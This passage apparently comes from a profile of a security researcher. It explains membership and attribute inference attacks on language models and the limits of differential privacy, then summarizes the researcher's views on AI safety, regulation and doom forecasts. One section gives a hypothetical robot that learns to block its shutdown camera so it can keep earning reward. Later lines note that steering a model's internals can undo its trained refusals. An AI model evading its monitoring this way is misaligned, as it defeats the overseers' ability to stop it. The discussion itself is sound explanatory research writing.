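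They scored the attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack rates a random member as more likely to be a member than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. No attack reached 0.6 on any model for Wikipedia, scientific papers, web pages, forum posts or mathematics problems. Attacks did better only on GitHub code, where the highest AUC was about 0.72. On the Pile as a whole, the best result against the largest model was 0.56.

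One of the two explanations Duan and colleagues offered is that developers train language models on huge amounts of text and show them most of it about once, so a single passage leaves little trace. When the group attacked other models whose developers had repeated the data, success rose with the number of passes through it.

The other explanation is that even "non-members" share text with the training data. In the average Wikipedia article from the test set, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data, and for GitHub code the figure was 76.9 percent. When the group kept only non-members with little overlap, the best AUC on GitHub code rose from 0.69 to 0.91. They did not recommend this as a test, because selecting non-members this way makes them unlike the members from the start.

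Several earlier papers had that flaw. Their members came from before a model's training cutoff and their non-members from after it, and they reported AUCs above 0.7. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by comparing Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 with articles created from August 2023 on. The AUC of the best attack on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. New articles mention new events and use new terms, so an attack can score well by recognizing recent text, without detecting what the model trained on. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they left open whether dates explain all of the difference.

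Their five attacks used little compute, so an attacker with more might still succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using LiRA, an attack that requires a lot of compute. LiRA trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of text and measures how the loss on each passage differs between models trained on it and models that weren't. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and generally used 128 reference models per attack.

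LiRA clearly beat guessing, so there is a signal that attacks using less compute miss. On models trained for one pass over a typical amount of data, though, its highest AUC was 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters, and its AUC on the largest model was only 0.553. It reached 0.797 on a model trained for ten passes over its data. Hayes and colleagues tested LiRA on a pool of passages, half of which were members of one model's training data. Of the 1,000 passages LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were. With ten non-members per member, only about 20 percent of the passages above the same cutoff would be members.

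The two studies are largely consistent. Hayes and colleagues showed that weak attacks account for part of the failure Duan and colleagues found, but even an attacker with 128 reference models learns little about a single passage that the model saw once. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones in 2026. Evans, Anshuman Suri and Xiao Zhang argued in December 2024 that the best possible attack needs the model's parameters as well as its loss, so an attack stronger than LiRA, which uses the loss, may be possible.

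In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combined weak signals from many paragraphs and found that membership inference works on language models when the attacker tests many documents together. This makes it more useful to a publisher checking a whole archive than to someone worried about one email.

### Attributes and populations

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and uses the model to fill in the rest. In the best-known demonstration, Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues guessed patients' genetic markers from a model that recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Jayaraman and Evans noted in 2019 that this demonstration was controversial because the dose is correlated with the markers. Anyone who knew a patient's dose could make a decent guess from general medical knowledge, whether or not that patient was in the training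 data.

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), Jayaraman and Evans tested this objection by comparing each attack with imputation, the ordinary statistical practice of filling in a missing value from known ones. The imputation method had the same background data as the attack but no access to the model. The earlier attacks did no better than imputation, and black-box attacks rarely did. A new white-box attack reliably found some people with a sensitive value whom imputation missed. Neither differentially private training nor removing the most exposed records stopped it, as one would expect if the attack relies on patterns that many records share.

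Distribution inference attacks try to learn about the population from which a model's training data was drawn. Suri and Evans defined distribution inference in 2022 as a guessing game. The attacker knows two possible populations, for example one that is 50 percent women and one that is 60 percent. The trainer picks one at random and trains a model on data drawn from it, and the attacker must guess which population the trainer picked. Such an attack could matter to a company whose customer base is a trade secret.

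Suri and Evans measured the risk as the number of records an attacker would have to draw directly from the population to guess equally well. In this example, one record gives the right answer 55 percent of the time and 100 records give it about 84 percent of the time, so an attack with 84 percent accuracy reveals about as much as 100 records would. They found that simple attacks often worked as well as ones that needed more computation. In 2023, with Yifu Lu and Yanjin Chen, they reported a black-box attack that beat the best known white-box attack in most settings. Adding noise did little to stop it, but resampling the training data to change the proportions worked well.

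Extraction is the most direct leak, because the model outputs its training data. In a 2024 paper, Jayaraman, Esha Ghosh, Evans and others studied smart-reply systems, which suggest short answers to messages and may learn from users' own emails or chats. An attacker limited to the normal interface could recover sensitive details in a handful of queries by exploiting the standard phrases that often surround them. Differential privacy defended reasonably well against this attack.

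### Privacy games, and what differential privacy leaves out

By 2023 researchers had defined these risks in many slightly different ways, which made results hard to compare. In *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, Ahmed Salem, Evans, Suri and others used a method from cryptography to define each risk as a game with exact rules for what the attacker receives and what counts as winning. In *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), Liu, Evans and Xiong summarize four of the games.

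| Game | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|
| Distinguishing | Choose two records and all the other training data, then say which of the two the model trained on |
| Reconstruction | Produce a missing record, knowing all the other training data |
| Membership inference | Say whether a given record was in the training data |
| Attribute inference | Complete a record from the part already known |

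The score in each game is the attacker's advantage over someone without the model, (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀), where p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it. Raising the success rate from 50 to 75 percent is an advantage of 0.5. Salem and colleagues proved that the games form an order. The distinguishing game gives the attacker the most help, so a defence that limits the attacker's advantage there also limits it in the other three. Differential privacy bounds the advantage in the distinguishing game, which is a strong argument for using it.

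Evans argues that people expect too much from differential privacy. In a 2021 talk he described it as bounding "certain types of inference risk". It hides the presence of any one record, but not statistics such as the share of women in a population, which hardly depend on any one record. Jayaraman and Evans had already placed attacks that infer such statistics outside its threat model in 2019. They also pointed out that a model's purpose is to learn statistical properties of its data, so someone has to decide which properties are secret. Duan and colleagues noted that the standard definition also does not immediately protect a paraphrase of a confidential product announcement, which reveals as much as the original but was never a record in the data.

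Liu and colleagues argue for measuring extraction because differential privacy limits only how much more likely training makes a model to output a passage, while readers and copyright holders care about how likely the output is in absolute terms. If someone could already produce a famous passage 30 percent of the time without the model, the bound they cite would still allow a success rate of about 54 percent after training at ε = 1. Conversely, a rare string may become a thousand times more likely, which is easy to detect, and still almost never appear. Liu and colleagues found both cases among fragments of corporate emails in a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Hayes and colleagues had similarly found that, among the training examples LiRA scored highest for membership, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

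Liu and colleagues therefore propose a separate measure based on the attacker's effort. A language model service is (l, b)-inextractable if any black-box attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to make it output any protected sequence of l tokens, the word fragments such models process. For b = 20, that is about a million queries. They estimate the risk from how highly the model ranks each correct next token, so a provider can check a text without running the attack.

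## What Evans says this implies for AI safety, 2018 to 2026

Evans has published much more on how machine learning fails than on what society should do about it. His views on AI safety appear mainly in talks, short essays and remarks in class. He has also taught several courses on the subject, but their reading lists show what he wants students to debate, which may differ from what he believes. Students wrote most of the public reports of those classes, so the accounts of his remarks in them are second-hand. For the 2026 course, according to *Class Blogs*, Evans reviewed and edited the reports before posting them.

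### What can be verified

In December 2018 Evans gave a talk at the University of Maryland titled *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy?* (Evans, 2018). In the abstract, he said he would survey reasons why building trustworthy machine learning systems is "inherently impossible" and then speculate on paths toward building them. He was a member of the National Science Foundation's Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning at the time, so he evidently saw some value in the effort.

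The case for impossibility is that machine learning models lack the precise specification needed to prove a program correct. Programmers write ordinary software by spelling out the steps, but developers use machine learning for tasks whose steps nobody can write down, such as recognizing a cat. Evans argued that if we could specify precisely what a model should do, we wouldn't need machine learning to do it. Without a specification to compare the model with, we can at best verify certain properties of it.

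His slides gave two examples. One property is that two models built for the same task agree on every input. The other is that a model's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly:

M(x) = M(x + δ) for every small change δ

Neither property guarantees that a model is correct. Two models can make the same mistake, and a model that labels every image a cat fully satisfies the second property. As Evans had noted in his keynote that May, any model that sorts inputs into more than one class must violate the second property somewhere, so researchers check it only around chosen examples.

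Evans presented results from such a check. His group added the black-and-white filter from feature squeezing to a small handwritten-digit model already trained to be robust. For each of 1,000 test digits, a program tried to prove that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could produce a wrong answer that the detector missed. It succeeded for 970. Of the other 30, the model misread 13 even unaltered, and 17 were vulnerable. The slide gives the error as 0.3 percent, but 30 in 1,000 is 3 percent. Each check took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.8 without the filter.

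This is a real guarantee, but only for a tiny model and a kind of attacker that Evans thought unrealistic. He listed both limits among the "huge gaps" in the field, where verification worked only for tiny models and threat models were unrealistic, though the real threats were also unclear. Experimental defences, which come without proofs, often broke quickly.

In the talk, Evans also sorted the harm that AI might do by its source. An AI system may get out of control and do unintended harm. Malicious operators may build AI to do harm, or other people may abuse a system meant to be benign. Nearly all of Evans's own research is about this last kind of abuse. The argument about specifications applies most directly to unintended harm. One slide quotes a company's apology to a man and his family after its software, with no attacker involved, mistranslated something he had posted.

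### How often an attack may succeed

Evans also compared machine learning with older branches of security. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, used part of the comparison in a 2019 talk and credited Evans. The success rates below come from Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, and the last column comes from Evans's slides.

| Field | Attack success rate researchers accept | Rate at which they call a defence broken | Attacker they assume |
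|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ | One with unlimited computing power, or limited only by resources |
| System security | 2⁻³² (1 in 4 billion) | 2⁻²⁰ (1 in a million) | One with stated capabilities, motives and rationality |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ (1 in 2) | 2⁰ (always) | An artificially limited one |

Cryptographers worry when an attack merely doubles a negligible chance of success, whereas in machine learning a defence that failed half the time could count as a success. Carlini used this comparison to argue that the field was less mature than the cryptography of the 1990s. He likened it to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave that subject its mathematical theory in the 1940s. He and his colleagues had re-evaluated the defences published at a leading 2018 conference and broken seven of them, even though the papers typically spent about half their length on evaluation.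 In 2025, attackers who adapted to the published safeguards of language models still got past most of them.

The comparison probably understates how much weaker machine learning defenses are, because the rows measure different things. The cryptographic figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at all, while the machine learning figure is usually the share of test inputs on which an attack works. An attacker who can choose among inputs has a better chance than that share suggests. If half of all malicious files can evade a filter and an attacker has ten random ones to choose from, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 percent.

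The standard less clearly suits a model that fails without an attacker. Security researchers want tiny success rates because an attacker searches for one input that works and then reuses it. Ordinary users don't search for failures, so a model's average error rate is a better measure of the harm they will suffer, and people can weigh that harm against the benefit. The number of uses still matters, because a system that fails once in 2²⁰ requests and handles a billion requests a day will fail about 950 times a day. Many people will mind if those failures are wrong drug doses, though few will if they are clumsy translations. Engineers reason about accidents this way, and this reasoning doesn't justify demanding a failure rate of 2⁻¹²⁸.

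A model that pursues the wrong goal is closer to an attacker. In *AI Control Problem* (Evans, 2018), his slides for a class that October, Evans gave students the example of a robot that earns 1 point for pushing a box into a black square and loses 0.01 points for every step. A camera watches the robot and shuts it down once it has pushed in one box. Suppose the robot could use a box to block the camera's view by taking 20 extra steps. It would lose 0.2 points but could then earn another point for each further box, minus the step penalties. A training process that rewards points will tend to find that trick if it exists, even though nobody is attacking the system and the robot has no hostile intent.

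In such a case the security standard does apply, at least in part, because training searches for weaknesses in the controls much as an attacker would. An average failure rate measured before that search is a poor guide to what will happen after it. But a threat model starts with the attacker's goal. Anyone can read the robot's goal from its scoring rule, whereas nobody can yet say with confidence what a large model trained on many kinds of task has learned to pursue, so its threat model lacks a goal to start from.

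### Apocalypse in the title

The robot came from a seminar called "How will Artificial Intelligence change Humanity?", which Evans taught in the fall of 2018 to no more than 15 students from any major. In his *Syllabus* (Evans, 2018), he noted that many forecasters expected most human work to disappear within a few decades, and proposed to examine whether these predictions were valid. One of the two main books for the first part of the seminar was *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people may be unable to control a machine much smarter than they are.

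For the class on control, Evans divided Bostrom's list of possible safeguards among the students. Some safeguards limit what the machine can do by isolating it from the world, rewarding it for good behaviour, stunting its abilities, or setting tripwires that detect trouble. Others try to shape its motives by writing its goals down directly, keeping their scope small, giving it a process for working out good values, or enhancing a mind that already has acceptable motives. Students had to explain why Bostrom found their method insufficient and why it might work anyway, then take a side. The assignment doesn't show which side Evans was on. His December talk does bear on the method of writing goals down directly, because if nobody can specify what it means to recognize a cat, specifying a complete set of goals for a superintelligent machine looks much harder.

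Evans gave the opening keynote at a workshop on offensive security in August 2018, titled "Mutually Assured Destruction and the Impending AI Apocalypse". In the abstract, Evans (2018) proposed to draw lessons from earlier arms races between attackers and defenders and consider how each side might exploit asymmetries in AI. His stated worry was about "malicious individuals and powerful organizations" misusing AI, not about AI acting on its own. He later admitted in a post about the talk, *Mutually Assured Destruction and the Impending AI Apocalypse* (2018), that he had been unable to work out a talk to match either the title or the abstract, "maybe fortunately for humanity". The title is therefore poor evidence that he expected an apocalypse. A press article excerpted on his group's website, in *Archive for the 'Talks' Category*, named Evans among researchers who predicted a long arms race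 in attacks and countermeasures. That is a reporter's summary, but it fits what happened to the defences.

Evans returned to the subject in the fall of 2023 with a graduate seminar, *Risks and Benefits of Generative AI and LLMs* (Evans, 2023). Teams of students led discussions on topics from alignment and jailbreaks to hallucination and watermarks, and other teams wrote them up. Those weekly posts are mostly the students' work, so they are little evidence of Evans's own opinions. He taught one class himself, on regulating dangerous technologies, and added excerpts from the 2018 keynote to the slides he posted. When a group of students compared AI with tobacco products, he pointed them to "The Dragon in the Room", a talk he had given at Google with a similar analogy. The comparison suggests that he takes regulation seriously, but it doesn't show which rules he would favour.

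### Bias, censorship and liability

Evans has been more specific about systems already in use. In a 2019 essay for BRINK News, *AI Systems Are Complex and Fragile*, he warned organizations about four ways models can fail. They may learn incidental patterns in the training data, like the model that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but had learned to recognize snow. Attackers may fool them with adversarial examples. They may also repeat bias in their data or reveal private records.

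Evans advised limiting trust in such systems and considering simpler methods first. For example, a model for predicting which offenders would reoffend was suspected of racial bias, and researchers found that three rules based on age, sex and number of prior offences predicted equally well. People can inspect three rules, which partly avoids the problem of verification. This works only where a simple method performs about as well, which is not the case for translation or conversation.

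In December 2020 Evans and Thomas Nachbar, a law professor at Virginia, published an essay on how the law views algorithmic accountability, including the legal limits on adjusting an algorithm to counter inequity. Because of these limits, a developer who knows how to reduce a bias may not be allowed to use every method that works. In the fall of 2025 Evans taught a course on law and AI jointly with Nachbar's law school class, and its topics included fairness and privacy.

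His group's recent research looks for bias and censorship inside language models. Hannah Cyberey, who led much of it as his doctoral student, argued in her thesis that auditors should test a model for its intended use and measure more finely than pass or fail. In a paper presented in November 2025, Cyberey, Yangfeng Ji and Evans found that they could identify a model's internal representation of a concept such as gender and adjust it to reduce bias. Evans reported in a talk on this work that the same kind of intervention could also control a model's censorship, and that neither use made the model worse overall. He had presented the censorship work in March 2025 in a short workshop talk called "Steering around Censorship".

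These findings support his view that people need to measure and control models from the inside, because tests of their outward behavior are inadequate. They also raise a worry beyond the research itself, that if someone with access to a model's internals can turn down political censorship, the developer of an openly published model can't count on its other trained refusals to survive either.

Evans addressed the question of responsibility in February 2026, when a class discussed an Ohio bill that would fine AI companies up to $50,000 if their models suggest that users harm themselves or others. According to *Class 12*, by Bernas, O'Dwyer and colleagues, he objected that "developer" is vague. It might mean the company that trains a model, the one that deploys it, the one that builds a website around it or the one that sells the service. A company that keeps its model behind its own interface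 may also bear a different responsibility from one that publishes the parameters for others to modify.

He told the class that courts had issued very few substantial liability judgments against software vendors, even where the software clearly caused harm and its makers had ignored well-established practices. He thought plaintiffs could establish liability without new regulation, which might clarify some issues but might also give a defence to a vendor that followed the rules and still caused harm. He accepted that differing state laws are a valid concern, but thought the federal government was not very effective at passing laws, and noted that states copy each other. California modelled a privacy law on Europe's, and Virginia and other states followed. The students recorded his question about whether AI companies should report dangerous users to the police, but no answer.

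Evans also worked on the remedy phase of the US government's antitrust case against Google. The proposed remedy would have made Google share data on how people search, and Google objected that it couldn't do so without compromising privacy. In April 2026 he was working on a case about privacy in language models, and he told students that he accepts only cases he supports.

### Doom and optimism in 2026

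Evans made that remark in "AI and Humanity", an undergraduate course he taught in the spring of 2026. In the preliminary *Syllabus*, he described its focus as "unintended harms from AI and intended abuses of AI systems", much the same division as in his 2018 talk. The topics ranged from copyright and economic disruption to safety, and *Upcoming Schedule* lists Evans as the presenter of a news item on AI safety and the US Department of War. The readings included *AI 2027*, which forecasts very rapid progress with possibly disastrous results, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts slow adoption. Hossain, Chen and colleagues reported in *Class 4* that most of the students found the second more realistic, but attributed no preference to Evans.

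In March he taught the history of nuclear weapons and the attempts to control them. *Class 15*, by Ramaka, Pavuloori and colleagues, recounts his explanation that the first test-ban agreements left out underground tests because nobody could reliably detect them. Seismometers pick up the shock waves, but analysts have to separate explosions from earthquakes by breaking each signal into its component frequencies, which once took more computation than seemed feasible. The fast Fourier transform, an algorithm published in 1965, made this practical by cutting the steps needed for a signal of a million samples from a trillion to roughly 20 million. A treaty to ban all nuclear tests followed in 1996.

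Evans taught this as history, but it clearly applies to rules for AI too. Governments can enforce a limit only if someone can tell when a developer has broken it. In 2018 Evans thought that verification worked only for tiny models, so regulators would have had no tool like the seismometer to check compliance with a rule that required proof of safety.

Five days later he argued openly against pessimism. His main example was Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s. Instead, famine deaths fell, partly because of better seeds, irrigation and fertilizer. On the course page, *Schedule for Final Presentations*, Evans advised students to keep a barf bag nearby when they opened the book. In *Class 16*, Hossain, Chen and colleagues summed up the lesson as "Doomerism is dangerous and defeatist", but added that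 an optimist need not ignore real harms. Evans contrasted Ehrlich with the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in a 1955 essay that humanity had come through similar tests before and would probably do so again.

Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of disaster, but it is weaker evidence that disaster is unlikely. People can look back only on the dangers that humanity survived, so the record would look encouraging even if the risks had been high. Evans's own research also shows how a good record can mislead. Feature squeezing caught nearly all the attacks on handwritten digits that didn't account for it, but did far worse against one designed to beat it.

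He is wary of some optimistic forecasts too. In January 2026 he told the class that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was too hopeful in suggesting that AI could help end global poverty within five to ten years, because poverty is largely not a technological problem. As a warning, he cited his own 2014 prediction that poverty would end within 15 years. He remains optimistic about work. In April 2026 he said he still agreed with a prediction he had made about five years earlier, in a talk at an adult education fundraiser, that there would be jobs for everyone that draw on their humanity.

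At the same session, a student asked Evans for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI will end humanity. Bernas, O’Dwyer and colleagues recorded in *Class 25* that Evans put it at essentially 0 if doom means the end of humanity and of everything good. He also said that the subject distracts people from working on problems they could solve.

"Essentially 0" covers a wide range of probabilities, and whether the subject is a distraction depends partly on how small the probability is. In conversation, someone might call both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 4 billion negligible. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance of everyone dying equals about 8 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 4 billion chance equals about two.
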